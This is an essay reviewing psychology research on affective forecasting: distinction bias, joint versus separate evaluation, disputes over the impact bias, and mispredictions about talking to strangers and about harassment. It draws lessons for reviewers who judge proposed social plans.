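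In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Zhang describe someone choosing between an interesting job at $60,000 a year and a tedious one at $70,000. While she compares the offers, the extra $10,000 looks important. Once she has taken a job, she seldom thinks about the salary she turned down, but she notices every day whether the work bores her. Hsee and Zhang argue that she will overestimate how much the salary will matter and may choose the wrong job.

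### A slope and a step

According to their theory, people who compare several amounts of something they want, such as money or living space, can easily tell which are better, so their ratings rise steadily with the amount. People who see only one amount can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. Their ratings therefore change little with the amount, except for a sharp rise near a reference point such as zero or the usual amount.

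If J(x) is the rating people give an amount x when comparing, and S(x) is the rating they give it alone, the error in predicting the difference between two amounts is

error = [J(x₂) − J(x₁)] − [S(x₂) − S(x₁)]

Hsee and Zhang call a difference quantitative when both amounts are on the same side of the reference point. S then hardly changes, and people who compare the amounts expect too large a difference, an error called the distinction bias. The difference is qualitative when the reference point lies between the two amounts. S then jumps, and the error should be small or even negative. Numbers can differ qualitatively too. To an investor who knows that the average return is 11 percent, a return of 2 percent is bad and one of 20 percent is good.

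Focalism can distort a forecast about a single plan, whereas distinction bias arises from comparison.

### Selling poems and reading words

Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine that they wrote poems as a hobby and were trying to sell a book of them on campus. One group saw four possible results together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each saw one result and rated how they would feel.

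| Copies sold | Comparing all four | Seeing only one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the results expected to be 5.20 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. When each student saw only one result, the difference was 0.72 points and not statistically significant. But comparison shrank the gap between no sales and 80 sales from 4.96 points to 1.68, because 80 sales look poor next to 240.

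The study shows that comparison changes what people imagine, but it can't show which group came closer to how a poet would feel, because nobody in it sold a poem. Students who rated four results on one page may also have spread their answers across the scale just to put the results in order.

The second study included real experiences. One group of students compared four tasks: reading 10 negative words, such as "hatred" and "loss", reading 25 of them, or reading 10 or 25 positive words, such as "love" and "win". They predicted how they would feel after each task. Other groups each read one list and reported how they felt on the same scale.

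| List | Predicted when comparing | Felt after reading one list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 negative words | 3.33 | 4.64 |
| 10 negative words | 4.00 | 4.62 |
| 10 positive words | 6.03 | 6.69 |
| 25 positive words | 6.73 | 6.27 |

The students who compared the lists predicted that longer ones would have stronger effects, but length made no significant difference to how the readers felt. The predicted gap between 10 negative and 10 positive words was 2.03 points, almost exactly the actual 2.07. Other groups were told about only one list and predicted their feelings without reading it. Their predictions resembled the readers' reports, so inexperience with the task does not explain the error about length.

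### A larger chocolate for remembering a failure

In the third study, 243 students at a Chinese university had to write about an event from their own lives while eating a chocolate. They wrote either about a failure, with a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success, with a 5-gram one. Some students chose between these combinations for themselves. Others chose for fellow students and were told to pick whatever would make those students happiest, knowing that they would never hear of the alternative. Two more groups each got one combination without a choice.

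In both groups of choosers, 65 percent chose to write about a failure and get the larger chocolate. But among the students who had no choice, those who wrote about a success rated the whole experience at 2.41 on a scale from −4 to +4, and those who wrote about a failure rated it at −0.71.

The students who chose for others were in much the same position as a reviewer. They wanted strangers to be happy and knew that each would experience only one option. They predicted ratings of 2.67 for the larger chocolate and 0.47 for the smaller one, but the recipients' actual ratings, 1.65 and 1.94, did not differ significantly. The choosers were nearly right about how pleasant it would be to recall a success, but they expected recalling a failure to be only slightly unpleasant, at −0.58, when it was actually −2.23. Hsee and Zhang conclude that lawyers, parents and policymakers can choose badly for other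 people even when they mean well and share those people's tastes.

However, mispredicting the chocolate may not fully explain the choice. The average predictions of those who chose for others add up to 2.09 for the failure with the large chocolate and 2.60 for the success with the small one. For those who chose for themselves, the totals are 1.35 and 3.19. If the task and the chocolate counted equally, most people in each group turned down the option that their group had, on average, predicted would feel better.

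To check whether the choosers were aiming at something other than happiness, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which combination would make other people happier, and 66 percent named the failure with the large chocolate. That supports their explanation, though the group was small. Another possible explanation is lay rationalism, Hsee and his colleagues' term for a tendency to give too much weight to features that seem rational, such as size or price. In one of their experiments, most people chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, but most of those who were asked which they would enjoy more named the heart. A reviewer might make both mistakes, overpredicting the benefit of a larger income and then giving it more weight than even her own prediction justifies.

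The same researchers got a similar result with noise and pictures. Participants who could compare the two options preferred a 72-decibel noise with a picture of an ugly adult to a 78-decibel noise with a picture of a cute baby. Among participants who experienced only one option, those who got the louder noise and the baby were happier.

### Grades, and a mixed replication

Hsee and Zhang also ran a version of the poem study in which a professor gave the book a grade from A to D. Whether students saw one grade or all four made almost no difference. Students know how good a B is without seeing the other grades, but few know how good it is to sell 160 copies of a poetry book.

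The bias should therefore be weaker where residents know a measure as well as students know grades. If a plan rationed travel by points, newcomers would not know whether 40 points was generous, but people who grew up with the system would know where 40 points could take them. So a difference in points that meant little to the first residents might matter a good deal to their children.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with 824 online participants. The poem study replicated, including the result for no sales. The word study did not, because people who compared the lists did not consistently overpredict the effect of the longer ones. These participants copied and pasted the words, whereas the original students read them, and pasting a word probably evokes less feeling than reading it.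 The failure is therefore weaker evidence against distinction bias, but Anvari and colleagues still describe the support for the bias as mixed. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt.

So the result that held up is the one in which all the participants only imagined their feelings. The evidence that comparison leads people to mispredict real feelings comes from Hsee and Zhang's original word study and their studies with chocolates and noises. That evidence deserves less confidence than the finding that comparison changes people's judgements.

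### What people notice only when they compare

Separate evaluation has serious faults of its own. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a survey in which people said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. People care how many birds die, but the respondents had no idea whether 20,000 was a lot. A reviewer who reads a single plan could be just as insensitive to the number of people it harms.

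Hsee and colleagues call an attribute evaluable if people can judge it on its own. They showed how this depends on background information by asking 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam. Some had no further information, some knew the average score was 1,250, and some knew scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

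| Background information | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Lowest and highest | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no information rated the worst and best applicants similarly. When students knew the average, their ratings roughly followed the step in Hsee and Zhang's theory. When they knew the range, ratings rose steeply from the worst applicant to the best, even though nobody had compared two applicants.

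Background information can also make the two modes agree. In another experiment, people judged two CD changers, one that held more discs and one with less sound distortion. Those who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one changer offered more if it was the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). When the researchers told people the usual range of distortion, the changer with less distortion got higher offers whether people saw one changer or both.

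A planner could therefore help a reviewer by stating the range for each important figure, such as the number of deaths a year under comparable plans. Ranges would be less helpful for predicting feelings. If a reviewer learns that flats in the various plans range from 70 to 100 square metres, a flat of 75 may look cramped to her. The family living in it won't have that range in mind, so she could show the distinction bias even though she read only one plan.

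People who judge options one at a time can rate the worse one higher. Hsee (1998) found that when people each saw only one dinnerware set, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) reports a mostly successful replication of Hsee's experiments. If different reviewers rated each plan alone, a plan that offers everything its rival does, plus a few clumsy extra services, could lose for the same reason.

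Comparison may also make judgements fairer. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2015) had people act as employers and judge candidates either together or one at a time. Those who saw candidates together relied more on individual performance and less on gender stereotypes than those who saw them one at a time. The employers' pay depended on how their employee performed in a later round, so they had a reason to judge well.

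In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 273 people said how likely they were to buy candy from students trying to reach a sales goal. Those who read about one student were more willing to buy if the student was close to the goal. Those who read about two students preferred to buy from the one who was further behind and needed the sale more. A reviewer who reads two plans together may likewise notice that one does much less for the people who are worst off.

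Comparing options side by side can weaken a preference without reversing it. In a 1996 study by Hsee, students who saw two programmers together offered a higher salary to the one with more experience, while those who saw only one offered more when that programmer had the better grades. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated this with 896 people. Participants who saw one programmer again offered more for good grades, but those who saw both offered the two about the same.

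### Judging programmes for other people

The judgements most like a reviewer's come from medical ethics. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people how ethical it would be to fund cancer treatment programmes. Some programmes saved more patients, and others spared patients more suffering. In their third study, people who saw two programmes side by side gave more priority to survival than people who saw them one after the other.

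Survival rates are hard to judge without a comparison, while most people can see that a painful treatment is bad without reading about another one. A reviewer of social plans might similarly accept more hardship for a small gain in life expectancy if she saw both plans together. Lemli and Landy regard the inconsistency as a bias, since the treatments are the same either way. But their results don't show which group was wrong. Comparing the treatments may have corrected a neglect of survival, or it may have led people to accept too much suffering for a small improvement in survival.

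Life in a new society may be among the hardest things to evaluate, whether a reviewer reads one plan or several. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024), a philosophy paper on life-changing choices, argues that people may give little weight to an option's subjective value, even if they care about it very much, because they find it hard to evaluate. Seeing two plans side by side makes it easy for a reviewer to compare hours worked and square metres of housing, but helps much less with comparing what an ordinary evening would feel like.

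### Ranking several futures

If three plans offer working weeks of 24, 22 and 20 hours and are otherwise the same, a reviewer who exaggerates the benefit of two extra free hours will still rank them correctly. But if the 20-hour plan has duller jobs, her exaggeration may lead her to accept the dullness to get the shortest week. A resident will notice the dullness every morning and may hardly ever think about the 24-hour week she could have had.

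However, this depends on where the residents' reference point lies. People who used to work 40 hours may regard all three weeks as short. Their grandchildren may think of 22 hours as normal, in which case the other two plans would be on opposite sides of the reference point, and the difference would matter more. Residents may also compare themselves with one another, which moves them some way back towards joint evaluation. (Relative standing is a separate topic.)

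A reviewer could also make the mistake of the students who compared 80 sales with 240. A modest plan shown next to three lavish ones might seem barely better than a bad one, although its residents would be quite content. A planner that wanted a particular plan approved could exploit this by choosing which alternatives to show. In *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people are unreliable and open to manipulation whether they judge options together or separately. He thinks a broader "global evaluation" would be much better in the right circumstances, but is often not feasible. It would be particularly difficult for whole societies, because nobody could list all the alternatives.

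Hsee and colleagues think comparing options is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable one, while evaluating them separately may be better for finding the one people will most enjoy, provided they will experience it on its own. Hsee and Zhang give two cases in which people should compare. A woman buying a dress for a party should compare dresses because the guests will compare them too. A university admissions officer should compare applicants because the aim is to find the most able students.

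A reviewer should compare plans when asking how many people each would kill, how likely each is to collapse, or how well each protects a minority's vote, because these things matter whether or not residents ever think about the alternatives. But to predict how everyday life would feel, she should consider each plan alone.

Hsee and Zhang suggest a way to judge options separately in a story about a man buying loudspeakers. He compared two models in a shop and bought the ugly one because it sounded slightly better, but its looks annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement. They think he would have chosen better if he had listened to each model in a separate room, written down his overall impression, and had a cup of tea in between. They did not test this procedure. A reviewer who used it to judge two AI plans would still remember the first while reading the second. Giving each plan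 to a different reviewer would avoid that, but some reviewers are harsher than others, so each plan would need several.

The two kinds of judgement could then check each other. If a plan wins only when reviewers compare it with the others, the reviewers should find out which feature made the difference. If the feature was two fewer hours of work a week, the residents may hardly notice the advantage. If the plan would prevent 20,000 deaths a year and its rival 2,000, the reviewers who saw only one plan probably missed something important.

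## Exam grades and elections: how large the errors are

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) tested whether people misunderstand questions about their future happiness, and concluded that this explains part of the impact bias. People who have just imagined an event tend to read "In general, how happy will you feel?" as a question about that event, but when researchers later ask how happy they are, the question doesn't mention it. Wilson and colleagues had thought they had answered the objection that football fans misunderstood the question.

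Much of the earlier evidence depends on whether Levine and colleagues are right, because all six studies of immune neglect by Gilbert and colleagues and the main studies of football fans asked about feelings in this way. Misreading the question is different from focalism, in which a fan understands that the question is about her general happiness but wrongly expects the match to dominate it.

### Obama's victory and a midterm exam

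Levine and colleagues surveyed students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, three weeks before the 2008 presidential election and again one to three days after it. Of them, 394 clearly preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. After he won, the researchers again randomly assigned each student to answer either a general question or one about the victory.

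The wording made almost no difference to the predictions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 on the general question and 7.50 on the specific one, and McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

The feelings students later reported depended heavily on what they were asked. Those asked about their general happiness had overestimated how strongly they would react, by 0.48 standard deviations among Obama's supporters and 1.44 among McCain's. (Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) But when the question was about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters felt about as bad as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters felt slightly happier than predicted.

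Predictions correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the victory and at only 0.30 with general happiness. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because it combines both candidates' supporters, and much of it reflects the predictable difference between Obama's supporters, who were pleased, and McCain's, who were disappointed.

Levine and colleagues tested how people read the general question by asking other students to imagine their candidate winning in 2012. Between 75 and 81 percent of those who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election result. Those who misread it this way predicted about 0.7 points more happiness than those who read it correctly.

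In another study, the researchers tried to prevent the misreading. Two weeks before a midterm exam, 181 psychology students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after getting their grade. About half first predicted how happy they would be about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Having answered those questions, they were unlikely to think the general question was also about the grade.

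Most of the students were too optimistic about the exam, and 140 of them got a lower grade than they expected. Of these, students who saw only the usual question predicted a happiness of 4.42 but reported 6.36. Those who answered the extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so their average error was about a third as large. Their predictions of how they would feel about the grade itself were also close (4.34 predicted, 4.04 reported).

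The extra questions clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. Among another 163 students, they raised predicted happiness after a bad grade by 1.46 points. They also made students more likely to read the general question correctly, but this accounted for only an estimated 0.14 of the 1.46 points. The true share may be larger, because asking people afterwards how they understood a question is a crude measure, but misreading is probably only part of the explanation.

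### Adding up the earlier studies

Levine and colleagues also ran a meta-analysis of 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants in total. They grouped the studies by whether researchers asked about feelings in general or feelings about the event, and whether they asked immediately or after a delay. The table shows how much people overestimated their feelings, in standard deviations.

| Question about actual feelings | Studies | Overestimate | 95% interval |
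| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In general, after a delay | 50 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| In general, immediately | 20 | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| About the event, after a delay | 7 | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event, immediately | 7 | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

People greatly overestimated their feelings when the later question was general and came after a delay. In the other three groups, the average error was not significantly different from zero. But only 14 studies asked about the event itself, and for those that asked after a delay, the interval runs from no error to a large error. The table is therefore weak evidence that people accurately predict their feelings about an event.

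Wilson and Gilbert replied with *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, misclassified others, included conditions designed to reduce the bias, and recorded some errors in the wrong direction. They also thought the new experiments' results had other explanations. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered each criticism in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013).

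When Wilson and Gilbert removed the conditions meant to reduce the bias, the overestimate for delayed questions about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53. When they corrected what they saw as coding mistakes, the figure for immediate questions about the event rose from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. In one disputed study, people had expected spring break to bring both more pleasant and more unpleasant feelings than it did. Levine and colleagues recorded this as no overall bias, while Wilson and Gilbert counted both errors as exaggeration. With only seven studies in a group, a few such decisions can change the average considerably.

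The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel about the event itself. By the critics' own figures, that second error is moderate.

Wilson and Gilbert also objected that Levine and colleagues had counted even a two-minute wait as a delay, when people are surely still thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues tested this with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, and their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered questions about how well written the article was averaged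 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

Even a short distraction can therefore make an accurate forecast look exaggerated. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' experiments on immune neglect, women read about a baby who suffocated in a playpen, then answered the same questions about the writing before rating their feelings. The distraction probably caused part of the gap between predicted and actual distress.

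Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that the extra exam questions had reduced focalism, as the fans' diaries had. A good reply is that both questions were about the grade, and students who answered them expected to think about it as often as the other students did. Levine and colleagues end by calling the impact bias "both dead and alive", because people exaggerate the effect of events on their general happiness even when they understand the question.

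### Intensity, frequency and mood

A better test measures each part of a feeling separately. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, did this with 643 students awaiting exam grades and 706 American students and other adults around the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted and later reported how strongly they felt about the event (intensity), how often they felt that way (frequency), and their overall mood. They also answered the ambiguous general question from earlier research.

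The table shows how far their predictions exceeded the feelings they later reported.

| Question | Exam, two days later | Election, same week | Election, three weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity | 0.36 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| Frequency | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Overall mood | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.76 |
| Ambiguous general question | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.98 |

All the scales ran from 1 to 9, except those for frequency and mood in the election study, which ran from 1 to 11, with each step standing for 10 percent of the day. Three weeks after the election, people had overestimated the time they would spend in the predicted mood by about 18 percent of the day. For most participants, who thought Donald Trump's victory was bad, that mood was anger or fear. The error was twice as large as in the week of the election, which suggests that people underestimated how fast their mood would recover.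 Their predictions of intensity were still nearly right.

In the exam study, mood forecasts were almost as accurate as intensity forecasts. However, the students rated how much the grade affected their mood, which people may not know, rather than the mood itself. The election study is better evidence about mood because it asked people how much of the day they felt happy, angry or scared.

In the election study, the average error in predicted intensity was near zero, but individual errors had a standard deviation of 1.78 points. Many people predicted much too high or much too low, and their errors cancelled out. A group of reviewers could therefore be right on average about how strongly residents would feel, even though a single reviewer could easily be off by two points.

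In three laboratory experiments, Lench and colleagues traced errors in predicting intensity to changes in how important the event seemed, and errors in predicting frequency to changes in how often people thought about it. This helps explain why intensity is easier to predict. A voter usually knows in October how much an election matters to her, but she can't know what else will be on her mind in late November.

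The accurate forecasts after the September 11 attacks fit this pattern, because Doré and colleagues asked people how they felt about the attacks rather than how they felt in general. In September 2001 the participants were about as afraid as they were angry, but they correctly predicted that a year later their anger would be half a point stronger than their fear. Only about a tenth of the original participants completed all four surveys, and those who did may have been unusually interested in their own reactions.

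In another study that Levine and colleagues describe, people recorded their feelings over several days a few months before the attacks and again a few months after. Their everyday emotions had not changed, but when the researchers asked them about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Whether a prediction of distress was accurate would therefore depend on which of these feelings it was compared with.

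### Knowing who will feel worse

Forecasts did better on relative than on absolute accuracy in Mathieu and Gosling's 16 studies, but the average correlation was still only 0.28, according to Levine and colleagues. If forecasts and feelings both follow a bell curve, a correlation r means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher forecast will also have the higher later feeling with probability

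½ + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.28, this is about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

More recent work comes closer to the reviewer's task of comparing situations rather than people, because each person made many forecasts. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, published in March 2026, Ella Moeck and colleagues followed 209 people in Australia for a week. Every evening, they predicted how they would feel the next day, and nine times a day they were prompted to report how they felt at that moment.

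People could tell to some extent which of their days would be better, but the actual differences were on average only about a quarter as large as the predicted ones. When someone predicted that the next day would be 10 points more pleasant than usual, on a scale from 0 to 100, it was on average 2.6 points more pleasant. For unpleasant feelings, the corresponding increase was 2.5 points.

If the same held for social plans, a reviewer who expected one plan to make people 10 points happier than another should lower that estimate to two or three. But the participants were predicting their feelings on ordinary days in their own lives, so the figure may not apply to new societies.

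### How small is a small error?

Moeck and colleagues conclude that errors in everyday forecasts, when they occur, are small. They compared each forecast with the average of the participants' responses to the prompts and with their memory of the day or week.

| Forecast, from 0 to 100 | Predicted | Average of prompts | Remembered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive feelings, next day | 46.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
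| Negative feelings, next day | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Positive feelings, next week | 46.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| Negative feelings, next week | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

"Small" fairly describes most of these differences, but not the one in the last row. People expected about 16 points more negative feeling over the week than they reported at the prompts, or two-thirds more. That error is 0.89 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. For their next study, Moeck and colleagues defined a small error as less than 5 percent of the scale. The weekly forecast of negative feelings exceeds that limit even when compared with what people remembered feeling, which was 8 points lower.

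The participants also expected a worse week than the days they predicted one by one. Their daily forecasts of negative feeling averaged 29.5, ten points below their forecast for the week. Perhaps someone thinking about a whole week pictures its worst moments, much as colonoscopy patients remember them. The weekly forecast was also part of the first questionnaire, and people may have used the scale differently before they had any practice with it. (It covered fewer emotions than the later ratings, but the result was the same when the researchers compared only matching emotions.)

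The weekly forecasts predicted who would feel worse at the prompts, but not who would remember a worse week. Moeck and colleagues suggest that this may be because a programming error left them with only 157 people for the memory comparison. For negative feelings, the small sample is unlikely to be the whole reason. The forecasts' estimated relationship with memory was −0.01, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.13, which rules out a relationship as strong as the 0.40 found for the prompts.

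In a second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni kept a diary for two weeks. Each morning they named the event they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel. Each evening they reported how it had made them feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15.

These errors are within the researchers' limit, but the events were only mildly unpleasant. Negative feelings averaged 1.71, just 0.71 above the bottom of the scale, so an overestimate of 0.16 is more than a fifth of that 0.71. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large, but people predicted their sadness and disgust accurately.

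Earlier studies of everyday forecasts differ even on whether people overestimate or underestimate their feelings. Two that Moeck and colleagues cite also found that people overestimated both pleasant and unpleasant feelings over a week, but another found that people underestimated both over two weeks. So the evidence that people forecast their feelings accurately is stronger for the next day than for longer periods.

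### Younger and older forecasters

Most participants in this research have been students, and older people may make different errors. Feng and Lu (2026), in *Divergent directions of bias*, asked 34 students and 34 people over 65 in China to read descriptions of pictures and predict how pleasant they would find the pictures. They saw the pictures a week later. The students had overestimated how much they would enjoy the pleasant ones, while the older people had underestimated it. Neither group made a reliable error about the unpleasant ones.

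The study is small, and looking at a picture for a few seconds is very different from living through an event. Earlier research on age is mixed. In one study that Feng and Lu discuss, older people predicted less accurately than younger ones, but the difference shrank when the question was about a particular event. This evidence is not enough to justify choosing reviewers by age, though a panel made up only of students might share an error that an older panel would not.

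*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examines whether people can predict changes in their lasting psychological traits, as well as their feelings, after an election. People change as they age, so for a society they would live in for decades, predicting changes in their traits may matter as much as predicting their mood.

### Which part of a forecast to trust

Suppose a plan includes a night-time curfew, in a society otherwise much like the reviewer's own, and she has lived under a curfew before. She can probably predict fairly well how annoyed residents will be when they think about it. To work out what it does to their average mood, she also needs to know how often they will think about it. Ignoring any feelings that linger afterwards,

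effect on average mood = share of time spent thinking about it × intensity of the feeling

If the curfew makes residents feel 5 points worse while they think about it, and they think about it for 5 percent of their waking hours, it lowers their average mood by 0.25 points. If the reviewer gets the intensity right but imagines them thinking about it 40 percent of the time, she will predict a drop of 2 points, which is eight times the actual drop.

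Intensity still matters. Levine and colleagues point out that years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it, and that nobody would conclude from the parents' ordinary mood that their other children need no protection. A reviewer who looked only at average mood could approve a plan that caused a few such losses. Strong feelings, even brief ones, can also drive people to protest or leave.

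Apart from whether a familiar event will be pleasant or unpleasant, a reviewer's most trustworthy prediction is how strongly people will feel about it while they have it in mind. The average of several reviewers' predictions of this strength is more reliable than one person's guess. A reviewer's predictions of how often people will have the feeling, how long it will last and how it will affect their general mood are less trustworthy, particularly for periods longer than a day or two.

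Even predicting the intensity of a feeling depends on knowing how much the event will matter to people. The students had taken many exams, and most of the adults had lived through several elections. A reviewer who has often waited for a late train can say how irritating the wait will be, though she will probably overestimate how much of the week it spoils. If a plan gives residents a kind of community that has never existed, she doesn't know how much they will come to care about it.

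## Conversations with strangers: when forecasts get the direction wrong

Wilson and Gilbert think people can usually predict whether an experience will be pleasant, but commuters around Chicago seem to be an exception. In experiments that Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder published in 2014, commuters who talked to a stranger had a more pleasant journey than those who sat alone, but other commuters predicted the reverse.

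Strictly speaking, they were wrong about a comparison. Someone may know that a chat and a quiet half hour would both be pleasant but misjudge which would be better. A reviewer choosing between two plans, or between a plan and the present, could make the same mistake.

### Talking on the train

*Hello, stranger?* (Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, 2022) describes the Chicago experiments and a larger one near London. In Chicago, the researchers asked some commuters on trains and buses to try to connect with a stranger, some to sit alone, and others to travel as usual. Those who talked had the best journeys. Commuters who only predicted their feelings expected talking to be the least pleasant.

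The strangers seem to have enjoyed the conversations too. According to Chicago Booth's *Mom was wrong*, people reported positive experiences whether they started a conversation or someone else spoke to them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that introverts and extraverts alike enjoyed talking. It adds that each conversation was a one-off, and that regular commuters may avoid talking because they fear getting stuck with the same person every day.

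The 383 participants in the London experiment boarded trains at Liverpool Street, Cambridge, Chelmsford and Colchester. The researchers randomly gave each commuter one of the three instructions. This time the same people predicted on the platform how they would feel, then reported how they felt after the journey. The table shows how positive they expected the journey to be and how positive it was, on a scale from −3 to +3 relative to a normal commute.

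| Instruction | Predicted | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Travel as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Talking was again the most pleasant, but this time the commuters expected it to be. They underestimated how much they would enjoy it by only 0.16 points (p = 0.047), and people who travelled as usual underestimated their enjoyment by slightly more. The differences between the groups are more trustworthy than the scores, which are hard to interpret. People who travelled as usual should have scored about 0, so perhaps taking part in a study, or earning a £10 gift card, cheered everyone up.

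People who dreaded talking could leave the experiment before making a prediction, and 11 percent of those asked to talk left, compared with 1 percent of those asked to sit alone. This probably does not explain the result, because even if everyone who left the talking group had predicted −1, the average for talking would have fallen only to about 0.54, still above the 0.40 for sitting alone.

Schroeder and colleagues have another explanation. In Chicago, forecasters imagined *trying* to have a conversation, whereas in London they imagined having one. The researchers had changed the wording accidentally because they worked from an early version of the instructions. To test whether it mattered, they surveyed 148 more commuters at the same stations. Those who imagined having a conversation expected a score of 1.00 for talking, and those who imagined trying to have one expected 0.48. The wording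 made no difference to their predictions for sitting alone or travelling as usual.

So people seem to worry more about starting a conversation than about having one. But the wording explains only part of the difference between the cities, because even the Londoners who imagined trying to talk rated talking slightly higher than sitting alone, though not significantly so. The evidence that talking to strangers is more pleasant than people's usual commute is therefore stronger than the evidence that people expect it to be less pleasant.

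Studies of other conversations mostly find that people are too pessimistic, but do not show that they rank their options wrongly. In *The Zoom solution*, people who talked online to someone with opposing views enjoyed it about 1.3 standard deviations more than they had predicted, and found it less stressful. The researchers did not compare these conversations with what the participants would otherwise have done. In a laboratory experiment that Schroeder and colleagues describe, people expected to enjoy talking to their romantic partner more than to a stranger of the opposite sex, but enjoyed both equally. Predicting a difference that does not exist is a milder error than ranking two options in the wrong order.

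### Anger expected, fear felt

In Woodzicka and LaFrance's (2001) study of harassing job interviews, *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, women were right that the questions would be unpleasant but wrong about which emotion they would feel. Anger was the most prominent emotion in the answers of the 197 women who imagined the interview, though only 27 percent predicted it, and just 2 percent predicted fear. Of the 25 women who faced the questions, 40 percent reported some fear and 16 percent reported anger.

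The women who imagined the interview wrote down how they would feel, while those who were actually interviewed rated a list of emotions. A woman who sees the word "afraid" on the list may report a mild fear that she would not have thought to write down, so the jump in reported fear from 2 to 40 percent is probably too large. The lower figure for anger is also uncertain, because 16 percent of 25 is only four women.

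As a second comparison, another 25 women had the same interview, but with three odd, harmless questions, such as whether people found them morbid. They rated the same list of emotions and were significantly less afraid than the women who were asked the harassing questions. So the harassment did frighten people, though hardly anyone who imagined it mentioned fear.

Which emotion people feel also matters for what they do. Among the women who were really harassed, those who were more afraid challenged the interviewer less (a correlation of −0.40), while anger was not detectably related to challenging him (0.05). A third of the 25 women asked why he wanted to know, but most of those who asked waited until he invited questions at the end.

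*Double victimization* reports that the more people expected to confront a harasser themselves, the more they condemned a woman who had not, and the less willing they were to recommend her for a job. Woodzicka and LaFrance add that courts have often taken a victim's silence as a sign that the behaviour was not entirely unwelcome. A planned society that measured consent by counting complaints would make the same mistake.

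In a study by Kerry Kawakami and her colleagues, some participants heard a white person make a racist comment about a black person, and others only imagined it. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* reports that those who imagined the comment expected to be very upset, but those who heard it were no more distressed than people who had heard no such comment. When choosing a partner, 63 percent of those who heard the comment picked the white person, compared with 10 to 20 percent of those who only imagined it. Kawakami told York University that people's reactions are "much more muted than they expect". Some witnesses may also have been unwilling to admit that they were upset by something they had let pass.

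Ten years later, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) reviewed research on targets and witnesses of prejudice in *Confronting intergroup bias* and concluded that people often overestimate how much it will affect them. Turning this into a rule for correcting forecasts would be risky. A reviewer who discounted every prediction of distress about prejudice would be more accurate about the witnesses in Kawakami's earlier study, but she would miss the fear in the job interviews, which the forecasters had not predicted.

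### Separate emotions and overall pleasantness

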